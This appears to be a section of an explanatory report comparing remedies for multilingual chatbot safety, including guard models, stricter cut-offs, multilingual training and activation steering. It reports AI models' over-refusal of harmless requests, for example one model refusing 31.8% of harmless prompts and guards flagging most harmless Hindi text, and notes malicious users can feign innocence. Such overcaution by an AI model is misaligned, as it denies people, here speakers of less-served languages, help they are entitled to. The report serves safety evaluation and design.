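A system that is unsure about a request could ask what the user means. Astroware lists this among the actions an application could take in response to HaloGuard's verdict. Asking would help when the system has misread an innocent sentence, and it would inconvenience the user less than a refusal. But a malicious user can give an innocent explanation, and the question has to be in a language the model writes well.

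The system also needs a rule for when to ask the question. If it asked whenever the smaller HaloGuard flagged a request, Hindi speakers would have to explain about two in three of the harmless requests in the test set. If it asked only when its confidence was low, it would never ask about the harmful requests it confidently misread.

Stricter rules are easier to add. Qwen3Guard labels content "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", and a cautious company can block "controversial" content too. Sabadin and colleagues tried this with the smallest version. In ten languages, the share of harmless sentences resembling harmful ones that it flagged rose from 40–50% to 78–85%. In romanised Hindi, it rose from 23% to 68%. If a guard can't tell harmful sentences from harmless ones that resemble them, a stricter setting adds protection mainly by blocking more of both.

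A stricter setting can still be right when a guard model separates harmful from harmless content well but has a badly placed cut-off. Tasawong and colleagues found that ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B best balanced catching harm against avoiding false alarms at a cut-off of about 0.1, well below the usual 0.5.

A model can give few unsafe answers across languages without refusing many harmless requests, at least when the requests are direct. In the 60-language test in *How I Aligned Your Model*, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5 27B each gave unsafe answers to 0.4% of translated harmful prompts, but GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8% of the harmless ones and Qwen refused only 3.5%. On the more elaborate 44-language test set, which comes from the 500 held-out prompts, Qwen refused 17.0% of harmless prompts.

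### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Data needed | Languages without data | Mixed-language text | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual training | Thousands of examples per language, mostly machine-made | Gains in at least 16 languages | Data written one language at a time | Can weaken maths and increase over-refusal |
| Adjusting activations | 64 examples per language | Helped two of three models | Tested one language at a time | Almost no delay, some extra refusals |
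| Guard models | Over a million examples for HaloGuard | Varies widely, even among claimed languages | Only partly covered by HaloGuard | Many false alarms in some languages |
| Translating first | A translator that works in the language | Depends on the translator | Language detection may fail | Delay and distorted requests |
| Stricter rules | None, though labelled examples help set the cut-off | Applies to any language | Applies to any mixture | Blocks many harmless requests |

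For a developer with full control of its model, multilingual training looks like the best main remedy. It reduced unsafe answers the most and also helped in languages left out of the training, and preference training removed some of its side effects. How much general ability the model loses probably depends on how well the developer mixes the data. Activation steering suits someone who runs an open model and needs a quick fix in a known language. A company that uses a closed model through a provider has to rely on guards, translation or stricter rules, and should choose among them separately for each language.

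Stricter rules make the most sense for a few very dangerous subjects. Refusing all detailed questions in Khmer about dangerous pathogens would inconvenience some students and doctors, but few other people. Applying the same caution to every subject would make the chatbot nearly useless to Khmer speakers.

None of these remedies covers mixed-language text reliably, and a developer can't fix that by adding languages one by one. The developer would need mixed-language examples in training and testing, preferably written by bilingual people.

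A small set of labelled examples in each language is worth collecting, whichever remedy is used. Aziz and colleagues adjusted a model with 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, which could also help a company set a guard's cut-off or find out that the guard isn't fit to use. At its published rate for harmless Hindi prompts, the smaller HaloGuard would flag about 22 out of 32.
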